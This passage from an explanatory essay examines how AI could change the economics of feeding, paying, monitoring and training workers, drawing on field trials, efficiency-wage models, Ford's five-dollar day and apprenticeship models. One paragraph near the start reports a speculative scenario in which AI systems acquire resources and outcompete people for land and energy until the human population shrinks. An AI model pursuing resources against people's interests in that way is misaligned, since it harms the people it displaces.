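Rising rents could cause the same problem even if machines stopped getting cheaper. If land is scarce, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's land case, housing a worker could cost more just as the worker's output became less valuable. In the food example, if the body's fixed needs rise from 1 to 1.21, the lowest cost per task rises from 2 to 2.20. An employer would then replace the worker with a machine that costs 2.10 per task, which was too expensive before.

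Korinek and Stiglitz add that outcomes could be even worse if the food and medical care people get now affect how productive they are later. Someone who can't borrow to pay for these during a bad year may be too weak or ill to earn a living when work returns.

In a more speculative part of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz consider AI systems that own resources and compete with people for land and energy. Prices could rise until ordinary people could no longer afford enough of either, and the human population would shrink. This could happen without starvation, since many people might have fewer children if they couldn't afford the space and schooling they wanted for them. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that people could keep a place to live if the law stopped them from selling their share of scarce resources to AI systems. This protection would depend on ownership rather than usefulness, and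 it would work only as long as the AI systems respected property rights.

### What happened when researchers fed workers

These arguments assume that food limits how much people can do. *The Economic Costs of Low Caloric Intake* (Schofield, 2014) tested this with 211 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India. The men weighed 46 kilograms on average. All had a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters) of 20 or less, and about two-thirds were below 18.5, the World Health Organization's threshold for underweight.

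For five weeks, 109 of the drivers received 700 calories of snacks and some cash each day, while the other 102 received only cash, according to J-PAL's *Increasing Caloric Intake to Improve Hours Worked*. Each package was worth 75 rupees a day, a little under half of a driver's usual earnings. The drivers ate the snacks, such as samosas and potato chips, in the study office between meals, so they couldn't give the food away and were less likely to skip a meal because of it.

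In the first week, the two groups worked about the same hours. By the fifth, the drivers who got food worked about 12% more hours than the others and earned about 9% more from their rickshaws. They also did better on tests that paid according to performance. Their results on mental tasks were 12% better on the first day, while gains on physical tasks, such as pedaling an exercise bike, took weeks to appear.

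The result for earnings is weaker than the result for hours. Averaged over all five weeks, the two groups earned about the same. More drivers left the food group than the cash group in the first few days, and those who left the food group had been earning 237 rupees a day, compared with 125 for those who left the cash group. Losing these high earners probably made the food look less effective than it was. But when Schofield recalculated the results under different assumptions about the dropouts, she could not rule out that the food had no effect on rickshaw earnings.

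The rickshaw drivers' hours rose at least as much as their earnings, so there is no sign that they earned more per hour. That hardly matters to the drivers, who choose their own hours and keep what they make. But an employer whose staff work fixed shifts gains from a worker's extra energy only if the worker misses fewer shifts or works faster.

In a trial that began on an Ethiopian rose farm in December 2017, Park and Kim (2026, *The effects of nutrition support on behavioral outcomes and labor productivity*) gave 173 workers a breakfast of about 500 calories every weekday for ten weeks. Another 174 workers got an 80-calorie snack and the promise of a food voucher. Before the trial, the workers ate about 1,950 calories a day, and half came to work without breakfast. Most were women in their twenties, who need at least 2,200 calories a day if they are moderately active. The workers given breakfast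 ate less at other times, so their total intake rose by 223 calories a day.

The breakfasts lowered stress, which Park and Kim measured with questions about mood, by 0.23 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average). But the workers did not harvest or pack more roses, and their attendance did not improve. The trial was large enough to detect a rise in output of about 5%. Park and Kim found no gain even among the packers, who earned a bonus for beating a daily target, though the trial included only about 70 packers.

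The breakfasts cost about 25 birr each, and a day's pay was about 30 birr. If a worker's daily output was worth roughly a day's pay, it would have had to rise by more than 80% to cover the cost of the meal. Simpler food would have been cheaper, but the farm would have lost money on any meal that left output unchanged. The workers were better off, at least until their moods returned to normal after about seven weeks, but a manager who cared only about profit would have had no reason to feed them.

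The two trials are easier to reconcile if a lack of food limits work mainly for people who are badly underweight. The farm workers had an average body mass index of about 20, the highest Schofield allowed in the Chennai trial. Among the rickshaw drivers, most of the improvement on physical tests came from those below 18.5. Park and Kim also saw slightly larger effects among workers who had been eating least, but the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

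A second, much larger study by Schofield looked at the Ramadan fast, when Muslims in Indian farming households eat about 700 fewer calories a day. Schofield compared harvests according to whether the fast fell in the busy sowing and harvesting seasons, and estimated that each fasting person produced 20% to 40% less when it did. Districts with few Muslims had no such losses.

Park and Kim object that people also sleep, work and worship differently during Ramadan, so the losses may not come from hunger alone. Schofield's best evidence on this point is that output also fell when the busy season came just after the fast. People recover from thirst and lost sleep within days but take much longer to recover from weeks of eating too little.

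### Daily meals and years of malnutrition

Weight may matter more to workers' productivity and pay than recent meals. *Nutrition and Labor Productivity in Agriculture* (Deolalikar, 1988) followed workers in rural South India and found that wages and farm output responded strongly to workers' weight for their height, but not to changes in how much they ate each day. Deolalikar attributes this to the body's ability to adapt to a short spell of poor nutrition more easily than to chronic malnutrition. This fits the energy equation, in which stored energy makes up for a shortfall until the stores run low.

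If so, the returns from feeding workers come more slowly than the simple model implies. A farmer who hires laborers by the day gets little back from feeding them, because much of the benefit goes to whoever hires them next season. A plantation with permanent staff would get more of the benefit.

The delay between feeding people and seeing them become more productive is longest when they are fed as children. Park and Kim cite research by Hoddinott and colleagues (2008), who found that food supplements in early childhood made people more productive as adults. An employer can't expect to profit from feeding a young child, though a government might.

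Workers can also lack particular nutrients. Park and Kim cite a study by Thomas and colleagues (2006) in which iron supplements led men to work more and get more done. For an employer, one advantage of iron supplements over breakfast is that they can fix a specific shortage without replacing food the worker would have eaten anyway.

Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Calorie Consumption and Wages*, studied how food affects wages across the whole Indian labor market, using surveys from 2011 and 2012 that covered about 70,000 people. They estimate that eating 10% more calories raises a worker's daily wage by 2.5% on average. The estimate is only 1% for workers in elementary jobs, such as farm laborers, cleaners and construction laborers, and 3.3% for all other workers.

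Kumar and colleagues compare these gains with the price of rice. An extra 250 calories a day cost 1.52 rupees and raised the wages of workers in elementary jobs by only 1.10 rupees, so the food didn't pay for itself. For other workers, the same food raised wages by 11.02 rupees.

If food mattered mainly as fuel for physical work, laborers should have gained the most. Kumar and colleagues suggest that better-fed people in skilled jobs think more clearly, and the rickshaw drivers' immediate improvement on mental tasks somewhat supports this. But people who earn more also buy more food, which would produce the same pattern even if food had no effect on pay.

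To deal with this problem, Kumar and colleagues used food prices, household spending and the education of the head of the household to predict how much each person ate, and then compared wages with the predictions. This method works only if these three things affect wages solely by changing how much people eat. Household spending is a poor choice because it depends heavily on what the household's workers earn. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their estimates of food's effect on wages too high. If so, feeding laborers would be an even worse investment than they estimated.

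### Whether hunger held wages up

Even where food makes people stronger, it may not explain their wages. In *The Demand for Food and Calories*, Subramanian and Deaton (1996) found that in rural Maharashtra, in western India, the calories needed for a day's activity cost less than 5% of the daily wage. They thought it implausible that poor nutrition was holding down incomes. Workers who can buy enough energy that cheaply don't need a higher wage to be strong enough for the job.

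Swamy (1997), in *A simple test of the nutrition-based efficiency wage model*, used data from rural India to test the model's main prediction, that cutting wages would raise the cost of each unit of work. Swamy found that a cut would lower that cost, so something other than hunger must have kept wages up, perhaps the need to get workers to try harder.

Despite these two findings, employers may still have a reason to care what their workers eat. The model assumes that workers spend their entire wage on their own food, but many share it with a family, so a raise may add little to what the worker eats. An employer who wants stronger workers might do better to serve lunch. In *Productivity, wages and nutrition II*, Bliss and Stern found the theory so hard to test formally that they preferred to compare its predictions informally with how labor markets behaved, drawing partly on their own study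 of an Indian village in 1974 and 1975.

People may also underestimate how much food helps them work and earn. Schofield asked Indians how eating the equivalent of one more meal a day would affect their work and earnings. More than three-quarters either expected no increase or had no idea. If employers believe the same, they will spend less on food than would be profitable, even where the workers are thin and the work is heavy.

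Before AI, then, employers probably had a financial reason to feed people mainly where workers were badly underweight or short of iron, did hard physical work, and stayed long enough for the food to make a difference. Such places still existed. J-PAL puts the number of undernourished people worldwide in 2020 at 720 to 811 million. But that number includes children, old people, and self-employed people like the Chennai drivers, and no employer profits from feeding any of them.

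Where workers already eat enough, employers have little reason to raise pay so that workers are better fed, and AI could hardly weaken that incentive further. The danger there is that pay falls below the cost of living, as Korinek and Stiglitz describe. Subramanian and Deaton's figure suggests that wages could fall very far before workers couldn't afford the calories for a day's work, though they would have trouble paying the rent much sooner.

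## Pay above the market rate: effort, turnover and morale

An employer who can't see how hard people work has a reason to pay them more than the minimum they would accept, even if they are already well fed. If every job pays the same and new ones are easy to find, workers lose nothing when a firm fires them for slacking. Paying more than other firms discourages slacking because workers who are fired would have to take a worse job. Higher pay can also persuade people to stay, or make them feel well treated and willing to do more in return.

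### The no-shirking condition

*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) works out how much extra a firm has to pay. In the model, a worker either works properly or does nothing, and *e* is the amount of money that would make up for the effort of working. Shirkers avoid that effort, but the firm catches them at a rate of *q* per year and fires them.

Call the value of having the job, compared with being unemployed, *D*. A worker will not shirk if the expected loss from getting caught is at least as large as the effort saved:

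$$qD \geq e$$

A working person gets the wage *w* minus the cost of effort, while an unemployed person gets benefits of *z*. The worker's advantage ends if they leave the job for some other reason, which happens at a rate of *b* a year. It also ends if an unemployed person would have found a job by then, which happens at a rate of *a* a year. Finally, people value future money less than present money, at an interest rate of *r*. Acemoglu (2024), in *Efficiency Wages*, a set of lecture slides, combines these into *D* = (*w* − *e* − *z*)/(*a* + *b* + *r*). Putting that into the first condition gives the lowest wage at which people work:

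$$w \geq z + e + \frac{e\,(a+b+r)}{q}$$

The first term matches what the worker would get in benefits and the second pays for the effort. The third is the premium, which the firm pays only because it can't watch everyone all the time.

Suppose effort costs a worker $30 a day and benefits are $50 a day. An unemployed person takes about seven months to find a job (*a* = 1.75), people leave jobs for other reasons once every five years (*b* = 0.2), and the interest rate is 5%. The last column of the table is based on 250 working days a year.

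| Average time to catch a shirker | *q* | Daily wage | Premium in the wage | Value of the job over unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 | $140 | $60 | $7,500 |
| Three months | 4 | $95 | $15 | $1,875 |
| One month | 12 | $85 | $5 | $625 |
| One week | 52 | about $81 | about $1 | about $144 |

The employee works equally hard in every row. Across an economy, the wage would fall by less than it does here, because firms hire more people when workers cost less. Unemployed people then find jobs sooner, so dismissal is less of a threat and firms have to restore some of the premium.

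Shapiro and Stiglitz's main conclusion is that there must be some unemployment. If people could find a new job immediately, *a* would be infinite and no wage would stop them shirking. As in the food model, people without jobs can't get hired by offering to work for less, but here it's because employers expect them to shirk at a lower wage.

AI could therefore lower the pay of people it cannot replace. If automation elsewhere makes jobs so scarce that finding one takes two years, *a* drops to 0.5 and the wage in the top row falls from $140 to $102.50. The job is still worth $7,500 more than unemployment, but only because unemployment has become worse.

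Employers can provide part of the premium as benefits instead of cash. If workers value a company clinic that they can use only while employed, it gives them the same reason to keep the job. An employer with a reason to pay a premium therefore also has a reason to spend on care, and that reason weakens if the case for the premium does.

### Turnover and gifts

Some firms pay more to avoid replacing people. Dube, Giuliano and Leonard, in *Fairness and Frictions*, studied a large US retailer that used fixed pay steps. Because of these steps, workers who had earned within a cent of each other got new wages ten cents apart. A 1% higher wage lowered the quit rate by more than 10%. Some of this was about fairness, since workers who ended up earning less than their peers were far more likely to quit, according to Equitable Growth's *The distribution of pay and the willingness to quit among U.S.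 workers*. Pay cuts can also drive away the people a firm most wants to keep. Seegert, Sandvik and colleagues (2020), in *Employee Responses to Compensation Changes*, found that cutting take-home pay by an average of 7% led many of a firm's most productive employees to leave, but had much less effect on the others.

In 1982 the economist George Akerlof proposed another motive, which economists call gift exchange. A firm pays more than it has to, and its workers return the favor by working harder than it could force them to. Gift exchange does not require the threat of dismissal, so it could work even where a firm sees everything its workers do.

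Experiments give gift exchange only partial support. In *When 3 + 1 > 4*, researchers hired 266 people for a job with no prospect of further work. Offering a higher wage from the start had no clear effect on output, but people who got an unexpected raise after accepting the job produced more for the rest of the job. The raise was about as cost-effective as hiring more workers. *Fair Wages and Effort Provision* reports that a raise in another one-time job improved performance only among workers who had felt underpaid.

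Unfair pay doesn't always reduce effort, either. In *Pay transparency, fairness perceptions and work effort*, Zubanov, Galchenko and colleagues (2025) told some Chinese workers that they earned less than others for the same work. These workers thought their pay was less fair, yet they produced more, with no loss of quality. A later survey found that they had thought of harmless explanations for the gap.

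### Ford's five-dollar day

The Ford Motor Company is the most famous example of a firm paying above the market rate. In 1913 Ford had to hire 50,448 men to keep an average of 13,623 at work, a turnover rate of 370%. One worker in ten was absent on a typical day. Raff and Summers (1986), in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*, recount how managers began taking an interest in workers' lives. When a drop-hammer operator's output fell suddenly, the company found that his wife was very ill and he was worried about the medical bills. It paid his debts, and his output recovered.

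In January 1914 Ford raised minimum pay from about $2.34 to $5 a day for workers who qualified, and cut the working day from nine hours to eight. Women and most men under 22 did not qualify at first. Inspectors visited workers at home to check that they were clean, sober and saving money. Thousands of people came to the plant looking for work, and the police turned a fire hose on them in freezing weather. So Ford was paying more than it needed to fill its jobs.

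Turnover fell to 54% in 1914 and 16% in 1915, and absenteeism fell to 2.5%. Raff and Summers estimate that output per worker rose by 40% to 70%. Profits rose too, although Ford had expected the plan to cost about half of that year's profits.

It is hard to tell how much of this the raise caused, because Ford was introducing assembly lines at the same time and a recession had made other jobs scarce. The recession alone may explain up to half of the first year's fall in turnover. Lower turnover saved the company little, because most jobs took little time to learn. Raff and Summers put the saving at about 16 cents per worker per day, or roughly 6% of the cost of the raise, though they left out some costs, such as the disruption when people failed to show up.

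Greater effort probably mattered more. A production foreman recalled that managers wanted twice the work for twice the wages, so "we just simply turned up the speed of the lines." But the raise doesn't fit the no-shirking condition very well, because an assembly line makes a slow worker easier to spot, which should have let Ford pay less. Raff and Summers suggest that shirking had also become more damaging, because one slow worker could now hold up many others.

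Raff (1988), in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford*, later rejected the efficiency-wage explanations and argued that Ford shared its profits to head off collective action. If that's right, Ford's workers got the money because they could have shut down a very profitable plant. A union has less leverage over a company when machines can keep its plant running, whether or not the company can see how hard people work.

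### What higher pay bought in recent studies

Better evidence comes from a large American company that set a minimum wage of $15 an hour at all its warehouses. About half already paid that much, and the rest had to raise pay by $0.50 to $2. The company's top executives set one minimum for all low-wage workers, so they hadn't picked particular warehouses for a raise. Emanuel and Harrington (2026), in *The Payoffs of Higher Pay*, compared the warehouses and found that an extra $1 an hour, or 5.5%, halved turnover. It also cut absenteeism by 18.6% and increased boxes moved per hour by 5.7%.

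The labor cost of moving a box therefore barely changed, and the company also saved on recruiting. About half the improvement in attendance came from the same people turning up more often, so the raise did more than attract better workers.

The company introduced the minimum during the pandemic, when warehouse work was unusual, but Emanuel and Harrington found similar effects at one warehouse that had raised pay by $2 an hour a few years earlier. They also cite studies of legal minimum wages, which had less consistent results. Tomato pickers in Florida became more productive when the minimum rose, but strawberry pickers in California became less productive.

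Higher pay can also improve attendance without improving the work. *Money or Monitoring* (Cai, Luo and Wang, 2025) reports an experiment with new hires at a Chinese maker of electric cars. Those who received a one-time bonus worth about 16% of three months' pay worked longer hours and were less likely to quit, but their managers did not rate their work clearly higher. The firm still gained more from the bonuses than they cost.

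Where jobs are scarce, firms may get effort without treating people well. In Lagos, 30% of workers surveyed for *Working Without Wages* (Musa and Sonnenstuhl, 2025) reported late or unpaid wages. The researchers set up a firm, hired 600 people, and found that unpaid wages made employees work harder at first, with no effect on attendance or hours. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog estimates that withholding wages would reduce a firm's output by only about 0.2%, even under unfavorable assumptions. Workers would have given up about $15 in pay, a large sum for them, to be sure of being paid on time.

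### Why automation targets well-paid jobs

Once a machine can do the work, pay above the market rate gives a firm a reason to replace the worker. Suppose two people with the same abilities do different jobs, one for $27 an hour and the other for $20. If a machine can do either job for $25 an hour, the firm replaces only the person who earns $27.

The replacement can benefit the firm while making the economy poorer. The firm saves $2 an hour, but the worker moves to a job that pays $20 and loses $7. The economy is $5 an hour worse off because the machine costs $25 and the worker it frees produces only $20 of output elsewhere.

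Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, state the condition for this kind of inefficient automation. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$\frac{w\mu}{\psi} > c > \frac{w\bar{\mu}}{\psi}$$

*w* is the basic wage for a group of similar workers, and *μ* is the multiple of that wage that a particular job pays. *μ̄* is the average multiple across the group's jobs, *ψ* is how many tasks a worker completes in an hour, and *c* is the machine cost per task. A firm automates inefficiently when the machine costs less than what the firm pays a person to do the task (the left side) but more than the value of what that person could produce elsewhere (the right side). In the example, *w* is $20, *μ* is 1.35, and both *μ̄* and *ψ* are 1.

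A cheap enough machine raises output. One that costs $15 an hour saves the firm $12 and costs the worker $7, so the economy gains $5. The worker loses $7 in both cases, so we can't tell from a firm's profits whether replacing people has made the economy more productive.

Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this pattern in US data from 1980 to 2016, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the results in May 2026. They compared 500 groups of workers, sorted by education, age, sex and ethnic background (Dizikes, 2026, MIT News). Within the groups most exposed to automation, wages fell most for people between the 70th and 95th percentiles, who were the most likely to have held jobs that paid unusually well for their background.

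On average, the workers whom automation displaced had been earning about 35% more than they could have earned elsewhere. Cost savings from automation raised the economy's productivity by about 3% over the 36 years, but the loss of well-paid jobs offset 60% to 90% of that gain, leaving a net gain of between 0.3% and 1.3%.

These estimates depend on worker rent, which can't be observed directly, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used several stand-ins, including how much people's wages fell after they lost their jobs and how rarely people quit. The results were similar across these measures. Rents can also come from union bargaining or licensing rules, so the 35% is not an estimate of efficiency wages alone. Acemoglu and Restrepo also assume the premium stays fixed when a machine arrives. In the example above, a worker who could take a pay cut from $27 to $24 would keep the job. Under the no-shirking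 condition, though, a firm might refuse that offer because it would expect the worker to slack off at $24.

Most of the automation in these data involved industrial robots and office software. AI may follow the same pattern where it can do a whole job, since firms will again save most by replacing people who earn more than they could elsewhere. But the wage premium may grow for people whose mistakes become more expensive, such as a technician who looks after a large automated plant. Shapiro and Stiglitz expect firms to pay more where shirking does more damage.

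### When passable work becomes easy

AI can remove the wage premium even when a person keeps the job. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, model a worker who can do careful or merely passable work. Careful work always produces something valuable, while passable work does so with probability *p*. The firm sees the result but not the effort, so it pays only for good results.

The firm can get careful work only if the worker gains at least as much from it as from passable work. If careful work costs the worker *c*ₕ in effort and passable work costs *c*ₗ, this requires

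$$w - c_H \geq pw - c_L, \quad \text{or} \quad w \geq \frac{c_H - c_L}{1-p}$$

A firm that wants careful work must pay more than enough to cover the worker's effort and outside option. If it settles for passable work, it can pay a flat wage that only just covers them. Fahn and colleagues call the first position a good job and the second a bad job.

Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only slightly easier. A chatbot can write a plausible report in seconds, but checking every claim in it still takes time. This widens the gap between *c*ₕ and *c*ₗ, so the firm has to pay more to get careful work.

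Suppose a good result is worth $400 a day and passable work succeeds 60% of the time. AI cuts the worker's effort cost from $160 to $152 for careful work and from $80 to $40 for passable work. Before AI, the firm paid $200 for careful work from someone whose outside option was worth $20 a day. At that wage, a worker with AI would net $48 from careful work but an average of $80 from passable work. The firm now has to offer $280 to get careful work, which would leave it a profit of only $120. It makes more by offering a bad job at $60.

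| Worker's outside option | | Job | Daily pay | Worker's gain after effort | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Before AI | good | $200 | $40 | $200 |
| $20 | With AI | bad | $60 | $20 | $180 |
| $100 | Before AI | good | $260 | $100 | $140 |
| $100 | With AI | good | $280 | $128 | $120 |

In the top half of the table, both the firm and its workers lose from a tool that makes the work easier. The firm might prefer that nobody had the tool, but it can't easily stop people using it. Each worker is better off with AI as long as pay stays the same, so workers are already using it by the time the firm changes the job. Fahn and colleagues cite a survey in which employees at over 90% of firms were using personal AI tools for work.

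In the bottom half, the worker has good alternatives, and the firm keeps the good job and raises pay. Anything that improves people's outside options, including unemployment benefits, can therefore help preserve careful, well-paid work. In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, benefits also raise pay, but they increase unemployment because the firm has no cheaper kind of job to offer. In Fahn and colleagues' model, benefits can stop firms from switching to a job that produces less.

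The danger grows if many firms switch to bad jobs at once. With fewer good jobs elsewhere, workers have worse alternatives, so bad jobs become profitable for more firms. Fahn and colleagues show that total employment can fall too, since less profitable firms advertise fewer positions.

All of this is theory, and it depends on AI helping less with careful work than with passable work. That seems reasonable for a tool that writes fluent first drafts, but it would stop being true if AI became good at checking work, because careful work would then get easier too. Firms could also use AI to catch poor work before paying for it, which would lower *p* and therefore the wage needed to get good work. Smaller pay differences between people who do the same job, along with less pay for performance, would be evidence for the theory.

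### Closer monitoring by AI

The warehouse company that Emanuel and Harrington studied did not systematically track each worker's output, partly because the quality of the work was hard to measure. A worker who fetches boxes quickly may knock other boxes out of place and slow down a coworker. Software that analyzed camera footage might detect this and raise the chance of catching poor work, which is *q* in the no-shirking condition. A higher *q* lets the firm cut the premium.

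The experiment at the Chinese carmaker shows how closer monitoring can hurt a firm, though the monitors there were people. Supervisors and engineers already visited each workstation about 11 times a week, for around five minutes at a time. Cai and colleagues had an independent team make extra visits to randomly chosen stations. Managers then rated the work of new hires at those stations more highly, but these workers were more likely to quit. Replacing them cost the firm more than it gained from better work.

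The extra quitting suggests that workers disliked being watched, but it is only indirect evidence of stress. The experiment also doesn't show whether closer monitoring lets a firm pay less, because the firm didn't cut the monitored workers' wages. And the results may not apply to a warehouse where nobody measures individual work, because the factory already had many visits before the experiment added more.

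AI would make monitoring cheaper but no more pleasant for workers. Suppose that closer monitoring of the worker in the first table cuts the time to catch a shirker from a year to three months, but makes each day $10 worse for the worker. The firm has to add $10 to keep people working, so it pays $105 instead of $95. That is still $35 below the original $140, so the firm gains if the software costs less than $35 a day.

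The extra visits lost the carmaker money because people who quit were expensive to replace. If AI can do part of the job or help a newcomer learn it quickly, the firm has less reason to worry about driving people away, so it might gain from such visits.

Monitoring may also save some jobs. A firm would replace a worker who costs $27 an hour with a machine that costs $25, but closer monitoring might let it pay the worker $23 for the same effort. Unemployed people may also gain, since firms hire more when labor is cheaper. But Shapiro and Stiglitz found that firms can monitor too much. In the version of their model where each extra worker adds the same output, a tax on monitoring would improve overall welfare. Each firm ignores that its own hiring shortens unemployment, which weakens the threat that keeps other firms' workers from shirking.

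### How much of the extra pay was a benefit

Some of the pay in a good job makes up for harder work. In the first table's top row, $50 of the $140 replaces unemployment benefits and $30 compensates for effort. Only the remaining $60 makes the worker better off than an unemployed person.

Quit rates can help show whether a raise is a real benefit or only makes up for extra effort. The warehouse workers earned 5.5% more an hour and moved 5.7% more boxes, so their pay per box hardly changed. If the raise had only made up for the extra effort, they would have had no more reason to stay than before. But they left half as often, so at least part of the raise was probably a real benefit. Ford's workers probably benefited too, since most stopped quitting despite faster lines and home inspections, though the recession gave them another reason to stay.

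Acemoglu and Restrepo's 35% estimate is meant to leave out extra pay for unpleasant or dangerous work. It may still include some pay for effort that their data don't capture. If so, displaced workers lost less than the estimate implies, since they no longer had to work so hard.

The size of a pay cut is therefore a poor guide to how much a worker has lost. In the example from Fahn and colleagues' model, pay drops by $140 a day, but the work also takes $120 less effort, so the worker is $20 worse off. If a machine replaces the worker in the no-shirking example, daily income drops by $90, from $140 to $50, but the worker is also spared $30 of effort, so they are $60 worse off. Closer monitoring cuts the same worker's pay by only $45 if being watched doesn't bother them, but they still work as hard, so they lose the full $45.

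## Training and skill: who pays for learning when AI can do the junior work

Training takes longer to pay for itself than a meal or a raise, and workers can take what they learn to another employer. In the 1960s the economist Gary Becker distinguished general skills, such as reading a balance sheet, from firm-specific skills, such as knowing one company's ordering system. General skills make a person more productive at many firms, while firm-specific skills are useful only at one.

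Suppose a course in a general skill costs $30,000 and raises a worker's output by $20,000 a year. In a perfectly competitive labor market, rivals would offer the trained worker $20,000 a year more, and the employer would have to match them. Bar-Isaac, Jewitt and Leaver explain that employers in such a market would not pay for the course, because the whole return would go into higher wages. The worker would have to pay instead, perhaps by accepting low wages while learning. If the skill were useful only at that firm, rivals would offer nothing extra, so the employer could keep enough of the gain to cover the cost.

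Yet many firms do pay for general training. Acemoglu and Pischke explain this in *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* by dropping the assumption of perfect competition. Changing jobs takes time, and rivals may not be able to tell how well trained somebody is. If the worker in the example can get only $8,000 a year more elsewhere, the employer can pay that and keep the other $12,000, profiting from a general skill as if it were specific.

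A firm has an incentive to pay for training only if the gap between a worker's output and pay grows as the worker becomes more skilled. A firm that underpays everyone by $10,000, trained or not, gains nothing from training them. The gap need not grow as a percentage of output, according to *Is wage compression a necessary condition for firm-financed general training?* (2004), though firms have more reason to train if it does. If pay is always 80% of output, for instance, the firm still keeps $4,000 when training raises output by $20,000.

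### When the job may not last

If the worker stays for five years, the firm gets back $60,000 for its $30,000. Now suppose there is a 30% chance each year that a machine takes over the job and makes the skill worthless. The first year's return is already at risk, so the firm expects to get back

$$12{,}000 \times (0.7 + 0.7^2 + 0.7^3 + 0.7^4 + 0.7^5) \approx 23{,}300$$

dollars. It stops training people for this job, even though the job will probably still exist in a year.

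| Chance of automation each year | Expected return to the firm | Gain or loss on the course |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $60,000 | $30,000 gain |
| 10% | $44,200 | $14,200 gain |
| 20% | $32,300 | $2,300 gain |
| 30% | $23,300 | $6,700 loss |

The firm breaks even at a risk of about 22% a year. At 30%, it might still keep a shorter course that costs $8,000 and brings in the same $12,000 a year, because the expected return in the first year alone is $8,400. So a firm that expects automation may keep teaching people to use current software but drop the training that would make them experts.

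At 30%, the long course is still worth taking. The worker can expect about $15,500 in extra pay, which together with the firm's $23,300 exceeds the $30,000 cost. If the worker contributed $7,000, both would gain. But many people at the start of their careers don't have $7,000, and a bank can't repossess a skill if they fail to repay a loan.

### Paying for training with junior work

People without savings have usually received training in exchange for their labor. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract reviews. That more than covers the associate's salary while the associate learns. If AI reviews the contracts, the associate has less to offer in return for training.

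Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model training as a bargain between a senior worker and a trainee. The trainee can't pay in advance or make a binding promise to pay later, so the senior worker teaches slowly to keep the trainee from learning everything and leaving.

A simplified version shows how slowly. Suppose a fully trained person produces *X* dollars a year, a trainee works unpaid for *T* years before graduating, and both discount the future at a rate of *r* a year. The trainee can leave at any time and earn a living from what they already know. To keep them, the senior has to make sure that their output at time *t* is no more than

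$$x(t) = X e^{-r(T-t)}$$

The senior keeps this output until the trainee graduates. Discounted back to the start, it is worth

$$X\,T\,e^{-rT}$$

A longer apprenticeship gives the senior more years of free work, but the trainee must start out knowing less. The senior gets the most total output from this free work when the apprenticeship's length, *T*, is 1/*r*. The trainee then starts with an output of *X*/*e*, where *e* is Euler's number, about 2.718.

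Now suppose that AI does simple work almost for free, so trainees' work is worth nothing to the senior until they can outperform the AI. Let *a* be the output of someone who can only just do so. *Training in the Age of AI* calls *X*/*a* the expertise leverage ratio. If the ratio is above *e*, trainees start out better than the AI, and training lasts as long as before. If it is lower, the senior has to teach them enough at the outset to outperform the AI, which leaves less knowledge to exchange for work.

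In an invented example, a fully trained person produces $200,000 a year and the discount rate is 10%.

| Output of a trainee who just beats AI | Ratio | Length of training | Value to the senior |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 4.0 | 10 years | $736,000 |
| $100,000 | 2.0 | 6.9 years | $693,000 |
| $150,000 | 1.3 | 2.9 years | $432,000 |
| $180,000 | 1.1 | 1.1 years | $190,000 |

Training can continue after the ratio falls below *e*. At a ratio of 2, the senior loses only 6% of the value, and trainees are better off because they reach full pay sooner. But if recruiting and supervising a trainee costs the senior $250,000, nobody gets trained in the case shown in the last row, even though a trained person would still produce more than the AI.

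AI can also make experts more productive. If it doubles a trained person's output to $400,000 while *a* is $150,000, training again lasts almost ten years and is worth about $1.5 million to the senior. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo calls this a race between the two effects, and the outcome could differ from one profession to another.

Rayo suggests that universities could teach students enough for them to start work more skilled than the AI. Someone other than the employer would then pay for the part of training that no longer earns the employer anything, much as a transfer could cover a laborer's basic food in the nutrition model. Governments can also pay firms to train workers. Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgment, according to Silicon Continent.

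### Learning from weaker mentors

Automation can slow learning even if every young person still finds a job. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, studies tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people can't fully write down. In the model, novices acquire it by working beside an expert, and in the next period they become exactly as skilled as that expert. Novices compete to work with the best experts by accepting lower pay, but pay can't fall below zero.

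In Ide's numerical example, each expert needs 1.7 novices, and better automation cuts this to 1.2. The novices that the best experts no longer need go to weaker experts who previously had no team. Output immediately rises by 68%, because machines do some tasks better and more experts are now producing. But fewer people learn from the best experts, so growth drops from about 30% to 10% per period. Three periods later, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines.

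No employer has a reason to prevent this. A novice would gain a lot over a career from working with a top expert, but can offer only labor in return, and AI has made that labor less valuable. Ide shows that the change lowers total welfare if people give enough weight to future income.

The slowdown depends on some strong assumptions, including that there is no upper limit to skill. The opposite could also happen, because if AI saved experts enough supervision to run more projects, the best of them might train more people than before. Ide thinks early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but that evidence is mostly about how many young people firms hire. There is little direct evidence on whom young people learn from, apart from press reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms.

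There is better evidence that mentors matter. Ide cites a 2026 study by Emanuel and colleagues, which found that young engineers at a large company got more feedback when they sat near experienced coworkers, and later wrote better code.

### When the cost of lost skill falls on someone else

A firm that automates a junior task also removes a chance to learn, but it bears little of that loss, because the junior could have taken the skill to another employer. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, models this problem. In the model, people learn by doing tasks, and those who have learned enough become managers, who use AI to create new tasks. Each firm is too small to affect how many skilled people its industry has, so it ignores how its choices affect learning.

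If people learn enough from their work, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In one, firms leave many tasks to juniors, who become skilled managers and create more tasks for the next generation. In this state, cheaper AI speeds up learning. In the other, firms automate most junior work, managers are less skilled, and cheaper AI pushes learning toward zero.

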